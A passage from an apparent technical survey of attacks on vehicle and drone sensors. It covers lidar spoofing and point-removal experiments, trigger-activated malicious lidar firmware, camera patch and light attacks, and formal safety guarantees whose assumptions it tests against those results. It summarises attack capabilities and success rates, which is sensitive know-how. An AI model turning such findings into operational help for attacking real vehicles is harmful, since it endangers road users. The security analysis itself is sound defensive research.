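There is very little public evidence of malicious attacks on road vehicle sensors. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, reviewed 184 papers and wrote that no significant cyberattack had affected publicly deployed programmes for connected and autonomous vehicles. Academic researchers had found most of the known threats. The survey is six years old, and many more automated vehicles are on the road now, so it cannot show that such attacks are still rare.

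A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a brief attack on a car's sensors could look like an ordinary perception error afterwards. Tesla had trouble identifying its own cars' crashes in poor visibility, even though nobody was trying to hide the cause. Aviation collects far more data, but Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that the FAA lacks continuous monitoring for jamming threats to aviation communications.

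IATA names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and much of this interference occurs around conflict zones, so many affected aircraft are probably not the intended targets. These incidents show that a false signal can reach many receivers at once, but not what an attacker could do after studying a particular aircraft or car and choosing when to attack. The experiments on road vehicles show that some targeted attacks are possible under favourable conditions. Neither the incidents nor the experiments provide a probability that a designer could use in a safety calculation.

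### Sensors of different kinds

The usual remedy for common causes is to combine sensors that work differently. In the calculation above, the shared cause disabled both sensors once in 100,000 hours. If a third sensor is unaffected by this cause and fails by itself once in 10,000 hours, all three fail in the same one-hour window about once in a billion hours. That is 10,000 times rarer than with two sensors. Another copy of the first two would have made almost no difference, because the shared cause would disable it too.

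The gain shrinks quickly if the separation is imperfect. If only one in 100 of the shared events also disables the third sensor, all three fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is still 100 times rarer than a total loss with two sensors, but 100 times more frequent than if the third sensor were fully independent. Engineers therefore need evidence about what the sensors share, including power, timing, mounting and software. It is easy to count too many sensors as independent. GPS and Galileo, for example, are separate systems, but one transmitter that covers all satellite navigation frequencies can jam both.

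Radar and lidar are the obvious candidates for driver assistance. Other makers of autonomous vehicles use them alongside cameras, according to Newsday, but Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla has since given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

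Readings from a second kind of sensor also have to reach the person or program that makes the decision. On 14 May 2026, a medical aircraft hit a mountainside in New Mexico while the military was jamming GPS in the area, and all four people on board died. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that the authorities had warned pilots about the jamming. Experts said that the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators will not name a cause before their final report in 2027, so it is not yet established that jamming was responsible. The crash does show that having an alternative to GPS on board does not guarantee a safe landing.

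Using different types of sensor can also make majority voting worse. Suppose fog hides a stopped car from a vehicle's camera and lidar but not from its radar. A controller that allows for one bad sensor then rejects the radar's correct reading, just as it rejected the correct range sensor C in the earlier example.

The designer can avoid this error by building the fault patterns around causes. Fog gives the pattern "camera and lidar", and a radar fault gives the pattern "radar". As with the range sensors, these two patterns together contain all three sensors, so it is impossible to tell from the readings whether the radar or the other two are right. A fourth sensor solves the problem if neither fog nor a radar fault affects it. The four sensors then form three independent groups, which protect against one bad group as well as three independent sensors protect against one bad sensor. But if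 wet snow covers all four, a single pattern contains every sensor, and no calculation on their readings can recover the gap.

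## LiDAR spoofing and the eight-degree assumption

The fault models so far treat a sensor either as accurate to within ordinary noise or as capable of returning any reading at all. A lidar measures distance in hundreds of directions by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker who points a laser at it may falsify only some of those measurements, so treating the whole lidar as faulty throws away useful information. If the attack covers only a narrow angle, the controller can discard that part of the scan and use the rest.

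In *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022), Zhang, Cheng, Niu and Clark build a safety guarantee for a delivery drone. They assume an attacker who can falsify navigation sensors and add false points to the lidar scan, but the false points must lie within a horizontal angle of about 8 degrees. They describe this angle as a physical limit of spoofing hardware. The figure comes from a 2019 experiment on one lidar model, and later experiments on the same model reached more than 80 degrees.

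### From a map to a trusted estimate

The simulated drone has a lidar, two inertial navigation systems and a map of fixed obstacles such as buildings. The controller runs one Kalman filter per navigation system, which gives it two position estimates. As with fault-tolerant CBFs, it first looks for an input that suits both. It consults the lidar only if there is no such input, and then works as follows:

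1. For each estimate, it calculates the scan that the lidar should produce from that position, by finding the nearest mapped point in every direction.
2. It looks for the shift that best aligns the real scan with the predicted one. This shift indicates how far the estimate is from the drone's true position.
3. If the two scans still fit poorly, it cuts one sector out of both and tries again, going through the sectors until the fit is good.
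4. It keeps an estimate if the fit is good and the shift is small, and drops it otherwise.

To measure the fit, the controller divides space into cells and describes the predicted points in each cell by a normal distribution. A real point scores e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the centre of the distribution in standard deviations. A point at the centre scores 1, so a scan of 1,000 points can score at most 1,000. The fit counts as good if the scan's score falls below this maximum by no more than sensor noise could cause. If noise never moves a point by more than half a standard deviation, each point scores at least 0.88, and the 1,000-point scan can fall short by about 118.

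This threshold is too strict for real scans. Its derivation assumes that, without noise, every point would fall exactly on the centre of its distribution, but points on a wall spread out along the wall. If they follow the fitted distribution, they score about 0.5 on average, so even a scan with no false points loses about 500. An engineer would have to set the threshold from test scans instead.

### The proof step that needs one sector

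According to the proof, when an attacker spoofs the lidar, some sector always contains all the false points. Once the controller removes that sector, only correct points remain, and the analysis for an unattacked lidar applies. The rest of the guarantee depends on this step.

An 8-degree limit doesn't guarantee that all the false points fall in one sector, because the algorithm divides the scan into fixed, equal sectors and the points may straddle a boundary. With 18 sectors of 20 degrees each, an 8-degree patch in a random direction crosses a boundary 40 percent of the time, and removing either sector alone then leaves some false points behind. Overlapping sectors solve this. If each sector is 16 degrees wide and a new one starts every 8 degrees, any 8-degree patch lies entirely inside at least one.

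The proof also assumes that a good fit gives the correct shift. This is reasonable in a street with varied buildings. In a long, plain corridor, the scan fits equally well at many positions along the corridor's length, so a good fit is weak evidence of how far along the drone is.

### The certificate and its bound

The drone's original controller multiplies the position estimate by a fixed gain and adds a constant to get its command. With a gain of 0.5, an estimate that is 2 m off changes the command by 1 unit. If the designer lets the command deviate by a total of, say, 3 units, that leaves 2 units for deliberate changes.

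A probabilistic barrier certificate B then shows that the drone is likely to stay safe under any deviation within the allowance. Here B is at most γ at the start and, unlike in the version described earlier, may rise by up to c per time step on average. The probability that the drone stays safe for T steps is then at least

1 − γ − cT

The bound falls steadily as the mission gets longer. With γ = 0.02, c = 0.0001 and ten steps per second, it is 92 percent for one minute and 38 percent for ten minutes. It reaches zero after a little over 16 minutes, so the theorem gives no guarantee for longer flights.

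The theorem's three numbered conditions are that the Kalman filters meet their usual assumptions, the controller finds a scan match at every step, and a suitable certificate exists.

As written, the third condition cannot hold for the type of certificate the paper computes. The paper requires B to be at most γ, which is less than 1, on the whole safe set and at least 1 outside it. Its method for finding B uses polynomials, which are continuous, so B would have to meet both requirements at the edge of the safe set. The usual remedy is to require B ≤ γ only on a smaller set of starting states well inside the safe set. The bound then holds for flights that begin there.

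### The drone simulation

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated package delivery in a city. In the first scenario, the attacker shifted one navigation system's position estimate by 20 m. The scan predicted from that estimate clearly differed from the real scan, while the scan predicted from the other system's estimate matched it, so the controller dropped the falsified estimate.

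In the second scenario, the attacker also placed a fake obstacle in the lidar scan, 10 to 15 m from the drone and within a 10-degree window. The controller removed the sector with the false points and again picked the correct navigation system. The drone avoided every obstacle, while one with a standard controller entered the unsafe area.

The standard controller used only the falsified navigation system, so it could not detect the error. A fairer comparison would have given it both systems and a simple rule for choosing between them. The simulation shows that the selection works when the false points fit into one sector, but it does not include wider attacks, missing points or obstacles absent from the map.

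### Measurements of the spoofing angle

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a self-driving car perceive an obstacle about 5 m ahead by spoofing a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. They could place false points across only 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view. At 5 m this is a strip 70 cm wide, which was too narrow to pass for a car. They reached a success rate of about 75 percent only by tailoring the false points to weaknesses in the car's object-detection software.

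Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, used better equipment and studied nine lidar models. On the VLP-16, they added more than 6,000 fake points across more than 80 degrees. They note that a car just ahead appears as about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker can now fake the whole car without exploiting a weakness in the software. The 8-degree limit came from the spoofing equipment of 2019, not from the lidar.

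Spoofing can also hide real objects. In one outdoor test, the attack scrambled the LiDAR data for a 10 by 10 m area containing five cars, and the detection software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, missed all five for more than ten seconds.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) moved the experiments to a private test road. In table-top tests, the attack removed at least 96 percent of the points within 20 degrees horizontally and 16 degrees vertically, even on lidars with a feature that had largely resisted earlier removal attacks.

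| Study | Lidar | Effect | Horizontal angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | VLP-16 | Added points | 8° |
| Sato and colleagues, nine lidars | VLP-16 | Added 6,100 to 8,000 points | 82° to 102° |
| Sato and colleagues, nine lidars | VLP-16 | Removed 97% of points | 85° |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Hesai AT128 | Removed 100% of points (90% over the wider angle) | 20° (60°) |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Hesai XT32 | Removed 96% of points (38% over the wider angle) | 20° (60°) |
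| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Velodyne VLP-32c on a car at 60 km/h | Added up to about 1,000 points | 3° to 10° |

The last row is much closer to the original 8 degrees. Adding a false wall to a lidar scan is harder when the lidar is on a fast car than in a laboratory, so that limit may still be roughly right for fast cars. A drone hovering over a delivery address is closer to the stationary tests. But the road tests relied on flat ground and a lidar at a known height, so they do not show how well an attacker could target an aircraft.

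The results at speed were more serious for removal attacks. A car with a Livox Horizon lidar drove at 60 km/h toward a pedestrian beside the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m away. The detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 m away, which is roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, the software always detected the pedestrian when the car was between 10 and 40 m away.

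The same test with the AT128 gave less clear results. Under attack at 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that distance.

No driving software controlled the car in these runs. In a separate test at 5 km/h, a vehicle running the open-source system Autoware stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car when it was not attacked, but hit the mock car when it was. This vehicle carried an older lidar, so the same attack might not cause a collision with the newest ones.

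### A wider angle

Suppose an attacker falsifies 80 degrees of a scan whose 1,000 points are evenly spread. About 222 points are false, and removing an 8-degree sector leaves 200 of them. No 8-degree sector contains all the false points, so the proof fails at the step described above. If none of the reduced scans fits, the controller has no usable scan match, which violates the theorem's second condition.

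The algorithm can detect this because the fit stays poor whichever sector it removes. But neither navigation estimate passes the test, so the controller drops both, including the correct one. This leaves the optimization with no constraints, much as in the earlier drone filter when no group of sensors was consistent. A real drone would need a separate fallback for this case.

The attack does no harm if both navigation systems are sound, because the controller then finds an input that works for both and does not use the lidar. It becomes dangerous when the attacker also falsifies one of the navigation systems, which the threat model allows.

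If the attacker can spoof 100 degrees of the scan, the obvious repair is for the controller to discard sectors somewhat wider than that and match the scan on the remaining 240 degrees or so. This works in a street with buildings all round, where the remaining points still determine the position. It may fail beside a single building in an open field, where the discarded sector could contain every useful point.

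*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the surroundings matter by simulating attacks on three programs that calculate a vehicle's position from lidar scans. One of them, hdl_localization, compares the scan with an existing map using the same kind of matching as the 2022 guarantee. Its average error stayed below half a metre where distinctive features lay in many directions, but rose to between 1.8 and 3.8 m, depending on the attack, where they were concentrated in one direction.

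A program that does not remove the false points is vulnerable even in places with many features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed false points to mislead scan matching in such places. In simulation, 87.2 percent of the attacks caused a position error of at least 3 m, compared with 22.8 percent for the older method. The new attack remained effective with about half the spoofing angle. In an indoor test with real equipment, it succeeded nearly every time against three programs, two of which also used an inertial sensor.

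The results from these programs show that a controller has to remove nearly all of the false points, since an attacker can design even a partial set to shift the match. They are not evidence against the repair, because the programs do not search for a suspect sector and remove it.

### Missing points

Under the 2022 threat model, the attacker can add points but not remove them. The fit test does not detect a clean removal, because it compares the score with the number of points in the real scan. If 200 of 1,000 points disappear, the highest possible score falls from 1,000 to 800, but the loss does not increase.

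All three numbered conditions of the theorem can appear to hold in this situation, but an earlier assumption about what the attacker can do fails. The algorithm treats the lidar as sound, so it does not search for a bad sector.

Removal attacks on newer lidars usually scatter many of the points at random distances instead of deleting them, and the scattered points lower the score. The algorithm may then detect that something is wrong, but it can remove the affected points only if they fit into one sector.

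A designer could fix this weakness fairly easily. The controller already calculates where the map's walls should appear, so it can count the directions in which it expects a wall but receives no points. Some real surfaces, such as glass, also return few points, so the designer would have to find out how many missing returns are normal.

The cars in the road tests need lidar to detect pedestrians, so hiding a pedestrian can lead directly to a collision. The drone uses a map to avoid buildings, and a building stays on the map even when its lidar points are missing. The danger for the drone is that the remaining points no longer determine its position, so the controller relies on the wrong navigation system.

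In 2025 tests by Nagata and colleagues on a real ground robot, attacks that removed lidar points shifted the position estimate from hdl_localization by 4.2 m, and attacks that added points shifted it by 2.8 m. Removal caused larger errors, of 6.1 and 8.4 m, in the two programs that did not use an existing map. The robot relied on its lidar alone, and the researchers had chosen a vulnerable place on its route.

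For the drone, the worst case would be a lidar error that matches the error in the falsified navigation system. If both are wrong by 4 m in the same direction, their readings agree and the controller drops the correct system. This is the same failure as with the three range sensors, where two bad readings outvoted a good one. Nagata and colleagues measured the size of the errors but did not show that an attacker could choose them, so this attack remains hypothetical.

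### Obstacles that are not on the map

The third mismatch can arise without an attacker. A construction crane put up after the survey can make the real scan differ from the predicted one, but the 2022 paper interprets any such difference as either an error in the position estimate or a spoofing attack.

Suppose the crane takes up 5 degrees of the scan while one navigation system is faulty. The controller compares the scans, finds points that do not match the map, and removes the sector that contains them. The remaining points fit well, so it selects the correct navigation system. But it has removed the crane from the scan as it would a fake obstacle, so the drone may fly into the crane.

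Every numbered condition of the theorem can hold during this flight, and the drone can stay in the safe set as the theorem guarantees. But the designer defined that set in advance, and it includes the air where the crane now stands, so the premise that the safe set excludes every real obstacle fails. The algorithm cannot detect this because, by its own criteria, the removal succeeded.

If both navigation systems agree, the result is no better, because the controller then does not use the lidar. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work, but a stationary obstacle missing from the map causes the same problem.

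A practical drone would therefore need to use the lidar to detect obstacles as well as to check its position. The controller can safely ignore a suspect sector when checking position, but when detecting obstacles it should assume that something may be there and stay away. An attacker could then block the drone's path with false points. Choosing a large s involves the same trade-off, and a blocked path is usually better than a collision for a drone that can turn back or land.

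### Compromised firmware

The attacks described so far all come from outside the lidar, so the attacker has to reach it with light from a particular direction. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) studies an attacker who has already placed malicious code in the lidar's software. The code stays inactive until an optical signal triggers it, and then it can add or delete points before the scan leaves the sensor.

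They demonstrated three effects on an autonomous ground vehicle running its normal driving software. In the first, the lidar stopped sending data and the vehicle made an emergency stop. In the second, false people appeared in the vehicle's path, and it swerved and eventually abandoned its mission. In the third, the code hid a traffic barrel, and the vehicle drove into it. The vehicle also had working cameras, but they did not prevent any of this. Each effect was demonstrated only once, so the tests give no success rate.

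The manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers install the code in a closed test environment. The experiment therefore shows what compromised firmware could do, but not how easily an attacker could install it on a commercial product.

The code in this attack can change points in any direction, so no limit on the spoofing angle applies, and the whole lidar would have to count as compromised under the 2022 guarantee. If one of the two navigation systems is also compromised, only one uncompromised source of position is left, and the controller cannot identify it.

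### What newer lidars prevent

The 2022 threat model also assumes that an attacker can predict when the lidar will send each pulse, which is necessary to make an obstacle appear at a chosen place. Many newer models vary the timing at random, so the attacker cannot predict it. Others send pulses in a pattern that the lidar checks for when they return, a feature known as pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but these features also disrupt spoofing.

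Sato and colleagues measured added points on seven models and could place a precise pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. They could not do so on the VLP-32c, which is from the same generation, because it sends two pulses at a time and false points appear in pairs. On the newer models, they could add points only at unpredictable distances. The number of points ranged from about 19,000 on the Livox Horizon to 28 on the Ouster OS1-32, with 113 on the XT32. The OS1-32 figure is low partly because they had no laser that matched its wavelength.

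For a drone with a newer lidar, the 2022 threat model overstates an attacker's ability to create precise fake obstacles and understates the ability to remove real points. The search for a single bad sector defends against an attack that the hardware already makes difficult, while the fit test doesn't detect when points disappear. Nagata and colleagues expect their 2026 attack to be less effective on newer lidars as well, because it relies on placing points precisely.

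Random false points can still cause a false detection, even if they don't form a convincing car, because some of the detection software in these tests reported a car from very little evidence.

### Defenses

Timing randomization worked well against fake objects for most of the detection software that Sato and colleagues tested in 2023. They modelled each lidar's measured effect on its scans and ran the software on the modelled scans.

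| Feature | Attacks that add an object | Attacks that remove an object |
|---|---|---|
| Timing randomization | Success fell from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%, depending on the software | Success fell by 35% on average |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Success fell by 3% on average | Success fell by 63% on average |

Attack success depended as much on the detector's training data as on the lidar. The table's figures for timing randomization come from five detectors trained on one dataset, KITTI. When one of these detectors was trained on another dataset, nuScenes, fake objects still fooled it 100 percent of the time. That version could recognize a car from as few as ten points, so it was easy to fool by adding false points but hard to fool by removing real ones. Making a detector more sensitive to protect against removal attacks therefore makes it more vulnerable to fake objects.

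Pulse fingerprinting does not reliably prevent removal attacks, though it initially appeared to be a strong defense. In a driving simulation at 40 km/h, removal attacks on the other lidars caused a collision in all ten trials when they began at least 18 m from the obstacle. The XT32, which has fingerprinting, had no collisions in 70 trials. Two years later, Sato and colleagues removed 96 percent of the same model's points within a 20-degree angle. A designer who had taken the simulation as proof that removal was impossible would have made the same mistake as with the eight-degree assumption.

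Another approach is to recover the scan after the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to separate the attacker's pulses from real reflections in the lidar's raw signal. The attack alone reduced the accuracy of three detection programs almost to zero. With the reconstructed scans, the best program found 92 percent of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 percent in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h.

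The method needs the raw signal, which lidars normally discard after calculating distances, so the researchers worked with a manufacturer to build a lidar that keeps it. A recovery rate of 73 percent is a large improvement for a car that would otherwise detect nothing. But it doesn't restore the 2022 guarantee, which requires every point outside the removed sector to be accurate to within a known noise level.

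A controller can also compare the motion calculated from the lidar with the motion measured by inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. Nagata and colleagues built a detector on this idea. In simulation, 96 percent of its alarms were correct (precision), and it caught 97 percent of the errors caused by spoofing (recall). After an alarm, the vehicle navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends, so it can hold an accurate position only for a limited time.

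Most drones and vehicles already have the sensors for this comparison, so it adds little cost. However, it assumes that the inertial measurements are correct, and the attacker in the 2022 model can falsify one of the drone's two navigation systems. If the detector uses the falsified system, it may reject a working lidar.

None of these defenses addresses compromised firmware. Timing randomization and fingerprinting act on the incoming light, but the malicious code changes the points afterwards. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that lidars accept only signed software, and that they prove to the vehicle's main computer which software they are running. They did not test either measure, and a signature does not help if the attacker inserts the code before the manufacturer signs it.

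## Neural network verification and perturbation limits in images

The lidar guarantee assumes that an attacker can reach only a limited part of a scan. Proofs about cameras usually assume that the attacker can alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. Even changes this small can cause a large error in a neural network that estimates position from an image. GUARDIAN, the filter by Rober and colleagues described earlier, defends against this kind of attack. It calculates a range that contains every state the received image could have come from, then chooses one control input for the whole range.

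### Bounds on the network's output

If no pixel has changed by more than ε, the original image lies within ε of the received one. The controller therefore needs only the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce for any image in this range, and doesn't have to identify the attack. Testing the images one by one is infeasible, because an 8-by-16-pixel image has 2¹²⁸ versions even if each pixel can take only two values.

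Neural network verification tools calculate bounds that hold for all these images. Rober and colleagues use a method called CROWN, which encloses each curved or kinked step of the network between two straight lines. Suppose a network estimates the braking vehicle's gap as 40 + 3 × max(0, z) − 2z metres, where z depends on the pixels and can vary from −2 to 2 under the permitted changes. The estimate then ranges from 40 to 44 m. Bounding the two terms separately gives 36 to 50 m, because it allows z to take different values in each term. CROWN replaces max(0, z) with a line above it, (z + 2)/2, and a line below it, z. The estimate must then lie between 40 + z and 43 − z/2, which gives 38 to 44 m.

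In a real network, CROWN repeats this for every layer until it has two linear functions of the pixels that bound the output from below and above. These bounds are always valid but can be wider than necessary, which makes the filter more cautious.

These bounds account only for the altered pixels. The network can also be wrong about an unaltered image, so Rober and colleagues widen the range by a second allowance, e, calibrated after training. With e = 2 m, the true gap in the example lies between 36 and 46 m.

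### The filter and its two assumptions

Instead of a barrier function, GUARDIAN uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. The designer supplies a function c(x) that is negative where the system has failed. For the vehicle, c is simply the gap. A program then works backwards in time from V_T(x) = c(x):

V_k(x) = min{ c(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

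Here f gives the next state and d is the disturbance. Continuing the calculation for long enough yields a function V(x), the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller always picks the best input and the disturbance is always the worst. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. For the braking vehicle without disturbances, V is the gap minus the stopping distance, which is the same function as h.

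At each step, GUARDIAN calculates the lowest V that the proposed input could lead to, over all possible states and disturbances. If this value is at least zero, the filter leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the input that makes the lowest V as high as possible.

The theorem guarantees that the true state never leaves the safe set. Besides the limits ε and e, it needs two assumptions:

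- Near the edge of the safe set, V is smooth, and for any convex group of states there, moving the input in one particular direction never lowers V. For the vehicle, this direction is harder braking. The designer can check this assumption in advance.
- Whenever the filter intervenes, the set of possible states is small enough. All the states in it from which a wrong input could leave the safe set must lie near the edge and fit into one such group. The size of the set depends on how the network responds to the current image, so the controller has to check this assumption while it runs.

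On a runway, the second assumption fails if the aircraft could be at either edge, because the two edges require opposite turns. In a one-dimensional example with a safe range from −1 to 1, Rober and colleagues show that the possible states can extend beyond one end if they stay about 0.01 short of the other.

The theorem therefore covers some cases in which the CBF filters have no solution. At 20 m/s, the vehicle cannot stop within 36 m, so no amount of braking is safe for every gap between 36 and 46 m. GUARDIAN still brakes fully. If the vehicle has been in the safe set until now, its true gap is at least 40 m and full braking will stop it in time.

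The first assumption needs a small correction because it covers only inputs that already point in the safe direction, while the proof also compares inputs that point the other way. Requiring the condition for all permitted inputs fixes this.

### The taxiing test

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line while taxiing at 5 m/s. A small network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images generated by the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 2 percent of the black-to-white range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

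Without the filter, the attack steered the aircraft off the runway. When the aircraft started from the same position with GUARDIAN running, it stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, some of the aircraft's possible positions lay beyond the edge, and the filter responded with the sharpest permitted right turn. To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories that the aircraft could have taken during a single attacked run, consistent with the images and with random rather than worst-case disturbances. All of them stayed on the runway. The test supports the step from a set of possible states to a safe input, but it provides little evidence about other attacks or runways.

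A second simulation replaced the camera with distance measurements to four landmarks. An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter let some trajectories leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept every trajectory inside. The verification tool returned wider bounds where the landmarks' layout made the position estimate easier to disturb, so GUARDIAN was more conservative there.

The same effect explains GUARDIAN's advantage over the CBF filters in the earlier one-dimensional comparison. A sensor disturbance of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower edge of the safe set, but only about 0.02 near the upper edge. GUARDIAN let the system approach the upper edge and held it back at the lower one. The measurement-robust CBF had the same state bounds but kept a larger distance. GUARDIAN also stayed safe at a disturbance of 0.2, where the measurement-robust filter fails.

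### Larger networks and larger systems

The program that computes V divides the state space into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. The theorem also covers only systems with one control input, although some systems with several inputs can be split into parts with one input each, as in the landmark example.

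Verification tools can handle much larger images than the 128 pixels of the taxiing test, but usually not within a tenth of a second. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that the leading tools now face. One set uses small vision transformers with 3,072 input values, lets each pixel change by 1/255, and allows 100 seconds per image. Another set has 1.2 million input values and allows an average of an hour per problem.

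These time limits are for hard yes-or-no questions, and the organisers of the transformer set removed the easy ones. A safety filter needs only valid bounds, so it can use looser ones that take less time to compute. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and so ignore rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that results extremely close to a limit can depend on numerical details of how the computer runs the network.

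### What the pixel limit leaves out

If an attacker changes all 128 pixels in the taxiing image by 0.021, the changes add up to 2.7. Turning one black pixel white is a total change of only 1, but it is almost 48 times the per-pixel limit ε. Raising ε to 1 would cover this change, but the range would then include every possible image and the bounds would be useless.

Precise, tiny changes to every pixel usually require access to the image data after it leaves the camera. An attacker with this access has little reason to limit the changes to 2 percent, except to avoid detection. Attackers without it have to interfere with the scene or the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts such attacks into those that change the scene, those that shine light into the camera and those that alter the camera itself. Any of these attacks can change a few pixels by a large amount.

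Changes to the scene can be as simple as a printed sheet. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian held a sheet of paper in front of a slow-moving car. The detection software recognised the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank and failed completely when it carried the attack pattern. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a sequence of images on a phone screen to control where a test vehicle went. The vehicle had instructions to drive straight on, but it followed the attacker's whole sequence in both test environments.

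Some attacks use light that people cannot see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used an infrared display to attack traffic-sign classification in physical tests. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how strong light can distort a camera's depth estimates and make the vehicle brake or drift. It also lists conditions that some attacks need, such as darkness for a projector or a vehicle that relies mainly on its camera. A scratch on the lens moves with the car, so searching the road for suspicious objects will not reveal it.

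Images can also exceed the perturbation limit without an attacker. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car with emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. Detection programs recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but flashing lights made the confidence fall repeatedly, at times below 0.4, so a driving system could lose track of the car. The effect appeared with cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, mainly in the dark.

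Feldman and colleagues began with 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They ran open-source detectors rather than Tesla's software on the footage, so their experiment doesn't establish what caused those crashes.

Glare also features in the nine FSD crashes that NHTSA is investigating. Tesla has said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this update or which vehicles had it.

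A designer could adapt GUARDIAN to handle small stickers, because the theorem only requires a set of images that contains the true one. The verification tool could let a 2 by 2 block of pixels take any value and repeat the calculation for each of the 105 positions in an 8 by 16 image. At 0.03 seconds each, this would take about three seconds per step, so the method would need faster hardware or parallel processing. The resulting bounds might also be too wide to use, since the block could hide the feature that shows where the aircraft is.

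### Attacks on commercial cars

An attack that fools one network may fail on another. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), stickers along the edge of a traffic sign almost always fooled the network they targeted. They fooled other networks up to 74 percent of the time, but had limited success on one with a different design.

Commercial cars were even harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models against three published attacks designed to hide traffic signs from them. They ran 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. In 28 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, one car missed a stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

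One reason may be that three of the four cars store a detected sign until they have driven past it. In the test, one second of visibility was enough for a car to still have the sign stored a minute later. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If it works 90 percent of the time at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds only 35 percent of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. A fake sign with a 10 percent chance of detection at each of ten such moments succeeds 65 percent of the time.

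Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70 percent of detections fail had no effect on a complete driving system.

These results are a good reason not to apply an attack's success rate on a laboratory network to a car on the road, but they are weaker evidence that the cars are secure. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph in bright sunlight, and an attack that works a third of the time would still fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. The attacks were also designed without knowledge of the cars' networks. The failures don't support the pixel limit, since a sticker that fails to fool a car can still change some pixels by far more than ε.

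### Errors on unaltered images

GUARDIAN also assumes that the network's error on an unaltered image never exceeds e, which output bounds cannot establish. For example, a network that always places the aircraft on the centre line has the tightest possible output bounds, because changing the pixels never changes its output, but on a runway 20 m wide it can be wrong by 10 m.

Lighting shows how hard it is to find one value of e for all conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a larger network that Boeing developed for the same taxiing task. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. For one combination of position and heading, it gave the correct answer for 125 dark images and the same wrong answer for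 765 others.

Watson and colleagues then calculated the highest probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 time steps, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it starts on the line and points along it. This probability was 3 percent in bright light and 55 percent in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 31 percent, which overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. Their model is coarse, and they warn against taking the absolute values literally, but the large difference between bright and dark is harder to dismiss.

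If engineers calibrate e on bright images, the theorem may not apply after sunset, even if nobody attacks the camera. They can add images of darkness, rain, and reflections on a wet runway. These tests can show that e is too small, but they can't rule out a larger error on an untested image. Calibration data can at best support a claim that larger errors are rare, while the theorem assumes they never occur.

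### Models of the camera and scene

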